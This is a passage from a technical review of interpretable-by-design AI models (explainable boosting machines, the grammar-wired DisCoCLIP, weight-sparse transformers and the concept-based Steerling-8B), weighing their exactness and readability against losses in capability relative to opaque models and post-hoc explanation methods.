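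A shorter description isn't always easier to understand, since refinement might replace two familiar parts with one efficient but baffling part. According to the paper's *parsimony criterion*, the refined model has lower total complexity exactly when the saving in representation is at least as large as any rise in the difficulty of interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues guarantee a large enough saving by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. The guarantee is valid, but choosing such a code requires already knowing which models people find easier.

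They hope that compression and readability will usually go together, because they conjecture that most of the important behaviour of a capable system is understandable. They also cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be split into a manageable number of parts that each depend on a few variables. The theorem shows that a suitable diagram exists, but not that anyone can find it in a trained network or that people will have names for its parts.

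The framework also shows what existing methods give up. Transcoders imitate each component separately, so they miss patterns that span several components. Attribution graphs only have to match the model as a whole, so their parts can be more natural, but it is harder to trace a claim back to a particular component.

The paper reports no experiments. Its bit counts come from a hand calculation on an invented classifier, and it leaves automating the search to future work. Even a successful search would supply only the diagram, and a rewrite explanation would also need equations between the diagram's boxes.

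### Building structure in or finding it afterwards

Exactness is the strongest argument for building structure in. A built-in Follows equation holds for every pair of people, whereas a swap that works in 70% of trials is only evidence of a tendency. But most of this exactness comes from fixing the box by hand. When Duneau let training set the boxes, an equation that should have held had an overlap of only about 0.5. After free training, a built-in diagram guarantees only the wiring and the no-influence arguments that follow from it.

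The two approaches also require work at different times. A text circuit needs a parser and a choice of boxes before training, and perhaps a location rule for every verb. Post-hoc methods start from a model that already exists, and software does much of the work. *CLT-Forge* trained a transcoder with 65,536 features for each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers, about a million in total, in 17 hours on eight graphics processors. A program can propose labels for these features, but someone ought to test each label.

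With a built-in diagram, the designer chooses the concepts, so readers know the terms. The model may not use them as intended. For example, "Is Andrew in the park?" became something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" When a network is explained after training, whoever sets up the method makes this choice instead. The size of an SAE's dictionary affects which features it finds, and the Jacobian lens can only show concepts that are in its vocabulary. But a search for features can still find a distinction that nobody thought to look for.

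Every answer from a text circuit comes from its diagram, so one can attempt a proof starting from any question and see which equation is missing. A post-hoc account covers only part of the computation, and only on the prompts someone measured. That may be enough to find out why a model made a particular mistake, but it cannot prove that the model will never behave in some way, because the behaviour might arise in the part the account leaves out.

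The approaches also fail differently. A wrong built-in rule, such as one that moves Alice when she follows Bob's advice, makes the model give wrong answers. An ordinary accuracy test can catch those answers, and a proof from the rule correctly explains why the model gave them. A wrong post-hoc explanation doesn't change the model's answers, so no test of the model will expose it. Researchers have to test the explanation itself, and Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines passed several of the usual tests.

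## Whether models built this way keep up in capability

An exact explanation is of little use if the model that allows it gives much worse answers than an ordinary one. The drop in answer quality is smallest when the inputs are already columns of meaningful facts, such as age and income, and largest for general-purpose language models.

### Decisions from tables

Rudin argued in 2019 that readable models often predict as well as opaque ones on data with meaningful features. Tull and colleagues repeat this claim, and their advice depends on it. If it were false, using a readable model for loans or bail would lead to more wrong decisions.

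Rudin's reason for expecting it is that many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well. If f\* is the most accurate model available and L measures error, one can collect every model f with

L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε

Researchers call this collection the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The larger and more varied the set, the better the chance that it includes a readable model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) cites research that found such sets to be large in practice. This doesn't prove Rudin's claim, because even a very large set could contain no readable models. Madsen and colleagues also use the finding to argue against post-hoc methods, since even a faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set, and another training run might have produced an equally accurate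 model that works differently.

Whether a readable model can match the best opaque one therefore has to be measured. The strongest readable method in recent comparisons is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Some versions add terms for pairs of features. An EBM has the same diagram as a linear model, except that a curve replaces each weight, so it is compositionally interpretable if its features have meanings.

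*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. EBMs had the best average rank (2.75), just ahead of LightGBM (2.80) and XGBoost (3.20). LightGBM and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. They are suitable baselines because, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), such methods generally beat deep networks on tabular data.

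However, the EBMs averaged 2,278 components on real data, while the three more compact methods had between 94 and 140. Two of those compact methods trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A model that trails by 1.4 points puts about 14 more of every thousand such pairs in the wrong order.

An EBM's size matters more to an auditor than to an applicant. The applicant needs only one value from each curve, so a model with 20 features and no pairs gives a sum of 20 numbers. An auditor looking for unfair rules has to inspect every curve.

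The additive form also shows how fixed wiring can reduce accuracy. If the features are combined only in the final sum, the effect of income can't depend on age. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) relaxes this restriction by giving a feature different curves under different conditions, such as one curve for people under 30 and another for everyone else. On real datasets, this narrowed the gap between additive models and XGBoost by a median of 37% for numerical predictions and 31% for classification. Allowing more conditions can raise accuracy further but makes the model harder to read. The basic EBM in this comparison had no terms for pairs of features, which may partly explain why additive models did worse against XGBoost here than in the 40-dataset study.

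*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that an additive transformer for tabular data performed about as well as its opaque counterpart on eight datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, predicted numerical values best. Methods that explicitly optimise for a sparse structure took much longer to train.

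Rudin's claim is therefore well supported for EBMs on tabular data, but less so for models short enough to understand at a glance. It also depends on someone having already turned the problem into meaningful columns, which nobody has done for photographs or text.

### Sentences wired by their grammar

In *DisCoCLIP*, Lo, Hawashin and colleagues (2025) moved beyond artificial stories and tested a grammar-based model on photographs and captions. They began with CLIP, an OpenAI model with one network for images and another for text. Each network produces a list of numbers, and CLIP scores a caption by how closely its list aligns with the image's. Such models are often insensitive to word order, so "a puppy holds a woman" may score about as well as "a woman holds a puppy".

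Lo and colleagues kept CLIP's image network unchanged and replaced its text network. A parser finds the caption's grammar, and a program connects the words accordingly. Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices, and a transitive verb is a three-dimensional array that combines a subject and an object into a vector for the sentence. With 512 entries per dimension, the full array would contain 512³, or about 134 million, numbers. The researchers instead built it from a chain of smaller arrays, which by their formula takes 61,440 numbers when the links in the chain have width 10.

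They tested the model on three benchmarks. SVO-Probes asks which of two images matches a caption. SVO-Swap and ARO ask which of two captions matches an image, where both captions contain the same words in different arrangements. Guessing gives 50% on all of them. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Text model | SVO-Probes | SVO-Swap | ARO, attributes | ARO, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisCoCLIP, separate array for each verb | 83.6 | 93.7 | 70.0 | 55.8 |
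| DisCoCLIP, one shared combining box | 83.7 | 47.4 | 55.1 | 52.4 |
| DisCoCLIP, word order without grammar | 78.4 | 84.2 | 63.1 | 52.7 |
| CLIP | 82.4 | 57.9 | 61.0 | 51.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 85.7 | 63.2 | 59.1 | 50.7 |
| BLIP | 91.6 | 36.8 | 78.5 | 52.9 |

On SVO-Probes, the main version of DisCoCLIP got about 20 more of the roughly 1,800 test pairs right than CLIP did, but scored eight points below BLIP. It did better on the benchmark's verb section, scoring 82.4% to CLIP's 77.6%, though BLIP scored 88.6%. No model did much better than guessing on ARO's relation test, which covers relations such as whether a bus is to the right of a building.

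The most striking result is on SVO-Swap, where DisCoCLIP chose the correct caption for 89 of 95 pairs and CLIP for 55. Lo and colleagues warn that 95 pairs are too few for a statistically robust result. The correct caption may also be the more plausible one, as with the woman and the puppy, so a model could sometimes choose it without relating the words to the picture.

DisCoCLIP also had the advantage of training on captions from the same benchmarks, whereas CLIP trained on captions from across the web. The other versions of DisCoCLIP had the same training, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of grammar. The version that used only word order got 80 of the 95 pairs right, so grammar accounts for at most nine more. The version with one shared combining box also followed the parse but got only 45 right, so a correct diagram evidently doesn't guarantee that its boxes will learn to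 distinguish the person holding something from the thing being held.

The new text network has 537,600 parameters on SVO-Probes and 28.3 million on ARO, compared with 63.4 million in CLIP's text network. It is smaller partly because its vocabulary is limited. Every word has its own parameters, and Lo and colleagues dropped SVO-Probes entries that contained rare words. If the word vectors have CLIP's usual 512 numbers, the reported sizes imply a vocabulary of 108 words for SVO-Probes and about 1,400 for ARO. The network has no box for a word outside its vocabulary, whereas CLIP accepts any text.

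Only the text half of DisCoCLIP has a grammatical structure. The image half is an opaque pretrained network, and the final score comes from comparing two lists of numbers that people can't interpret. The diagram shows how the caption's words combine, but not why the caption fits the photograph.

Related experiments with quantum circuits use much simpler language. *Mu-DisCoCat* (2026) attributes DisCoCat's limited success on new combinations to the amount of computation needed to learn its large arrays on ordinary computers. Quantum circuits are another way to represent these arrays. *Compositional Concept Generalization with Variational Quantum Circuits* (2025) reports that such circuits beat classical DisCoCat and matched multimodal transformers. But *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization* (2026) keeps its circuits small by reducing every sentence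 to two nouns joined by "is left of" or "is right of". Success on such sentences is weak evidence that the circuits could handle ordinary captions, and even weaker evidence that they could handle longer texts.

### Language that doesn't fit the wiring

A grammar-based model can process only text that its parser can turn into a diagram. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* describes a proof that every English text generated by a particular grammar has a text circuit. The proof doesn't cover text outside that grammar, which might include slang, typing errors or half-finished sentences. The parser may also produce a wrong diagram, and Lo and colleagues acknowledge that parser errors lead to badly formed networks and inaccurate meanings.

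Idioms are a problem even with a perfect parser. In "Bob kicked the bucket", ordinary grammar gives "kicked" two wires, one for Bob and one for a bucket. For the model to output that Bob is dead, its "kicked" box must behave quite differently when the object is a bucket. A neural network could learn this exception, but any equation about kicking would then need it too. The designer could instead treat the whole phrase as one verb, but then a program must distinguish the idiom from its literal meaning.

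Words with several meanings raise a similar problem. "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank flooded" start with the same noun state, although "bank" means something different in each. A transformer recomputes its representation of each word from the surrounding words. A text circuit could have a separate box for each meaning of "bank", but it would need a way to select the right one. If an ordinary language model makes that selection, the proof applies to a diagram that was chosen by an opaque component.

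### Transformers with few connections

Researchers can avoid the parser by keeping the transformer and training it to be more readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of training constraint. A structural constraint, such as sparsity, limits how the parts connect but lets the model learn its own features. A semantic constraint fixes in advance which concepts the model must use.

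In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, within each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, which left each neuron with few connections to trace.

The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping the task loss at a target level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head then copies the type to the place where the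 string ends.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal. The model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, as did dense models of similar ability. This explanation let the researchers predict a mistake on inputs outside the original task, as a good rewrite proof would.

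The quotation-mark circuit shows how the model does one task, but it isn't an equation that would let us replace the circuit inside another computation. Some of its parts also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't cover every connection, and explaining a single weight gives no rule for replacing a larger piece of the diagram.

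Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They consider such models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities" and had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think training could be improved considerably, but don't expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, released in 2020, and use them to study patterns that may also occur in larger systems.

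Sparse models aren't always this inefficient. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that, with limited training data, sparse language models can match dense ones using about 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. Those models were made sparse for efficiency and didn't need readable circuits. Fewer operations don't always save time, because current processors handle dense matrices much better than matrices with zeros scattered through them.

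*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. It tested 35 combinations of width M and activity level K and fitted the loss with

L(M, K) = c · M^α · K^β

The formula accounted for 94% of the variation. The paper suggests that wide models with few active neurons may not have to sacrifice performance. However, the model it studies further performs about as well as five-layer models trained on simple children's stories, so the suggestion needs testing on much larger models.

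### Transformers with named concepts

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, uses a semantic constraint. Madsen and colleagues, who both developed and evaluated the model, used a program to label more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 named concepts. They trained the model to detect those concepts as it learned to fill in missing words.

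A concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. It splits the transformer's final state into a part k̂ built from named concepts, a part û built from unnamed ones, and a remainder ε. The score for each possible word y is then

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of output weights for that word. The equation is exact, so a user can read off how much each named concept added to the score. But it explains only the last step. The concept module contains about 4% of the model's parameters, and most of the rest belong to an ordinary transformer that determines which concepts become active. If the model answered "kitchen" to the question about Alice, one could list the concepts that favoured that word, but there would be no equation for how "follows" had activated them.

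Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876, or 0.893 after further training to follow instructions. This is the share of the scores' total magnitude that comes from the module rather than the remainder. It includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show that people can interpret 88% of each prediction.

Steerling's need for a remainder is evidence that restricting the flow of information reduces capability. A strict *concept bottleneck model* predicts from named concepts alone, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this may discard information the task needs. Many designs therefore add an unnamed channel. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder from Steerling, which would have made concept contribution exactly 1, but they kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

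Naming a concept also didn't ensure that it behaved as its name suggested. After the main training run, the researchers added concepts' directions to the model's internal state to steer its writing. This worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The researchers then penalized the model for failing to detect a newly inserted concept. This resembles training on the PutGet equation, which requires that reading an attribute returns the value just written. In a controlled comparison, this training raised a combined score for concept and fluency from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2 and hardly affected benchmark accuracy. So training can supply some useful equations, but these concern individual concepts, not how the meanings of words combine.

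To measure how the concept module affects performance, the researchers trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that it imposes a small penalty that stays fixed with scale. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. At the smallest size, the module accounted for 89% of all parameters, which held those models back and made later improvement look steeper. The fitted curves approach a lower eventual loss with the module than without it, at 1.19 against 1.86 for standard next-word models, although the uncertainty is wide. It would be surprising if a constraint really improved the best achievable loss by that much.

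Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, and all used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on another set of tests, ahead of LLaMA2 7B at 27.9% but well behind LLaMA3 8B at 55.4%. The models also differ in their training data, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of readability.

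### Small datasets and new combinations

Structure can help when data are scarce, because the model has fewer relationships to learn. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes that additive models compete with neural networks particularly well on small tables. DisCoCLIP learned its SVO-Probes vocabulary from about 5,400 image-caption pairs, and all its experiments took about a day on a laptop. But it started with CLIP's image network, already trained on a vast number of pictures, so its success doesn't show that grammar can replace large-scale training.

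Compositional models ought to do best on new combinations, since the same box can work with different inputs. The results on swapped captions support this, and so do the quantum text circuits that handled larger stories than those in training. But Duneau's non-linear neural circuit failed on new pairings of people and places, and one grammatical version of DisCoCLIP failed on swapped captions.

The argument for structure also used to rest on the weaknesses of transformers. Duneau cites Dziri and colleagues (2023) and Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) for the claim that transformers have historically struggled to chain simple rules. The earlier paper tested tasks such as multiplying long numbers, and the later one changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Both tested the models of their time, and their finding is now out of date as a general claim about transformers. Frontier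 models now work through long sequences of intermediate steps and can run programs, and by late 2026 they were solving difficult mathematical and programming problems that require many such steps.

It may still hold for particular designs. *Mu-DisCoCat* (2026) reports that models such as CLIP struggle with new combinations. But CLIP dates from 2021 and reduces each caption to a single list of numbers without writing out any reasoning. Beating CLIP on swapped captions doesn't show that DisCoCLIP would beat a current multimodal model.

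The gap in general ability is much wider. Steerling solved 8.5% of the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Frontier models could solve nearly all of them well before 2026. Steerling also isn't a CI model, because most of its transformer has no interpretation. EBMs are CI models, but each makes one kind of prediction from one table, and text circuits work only with the words and grammar their designers provide. No one appears to have published a test of a CI model on anything close to the range of tasks that frontier systems handle.
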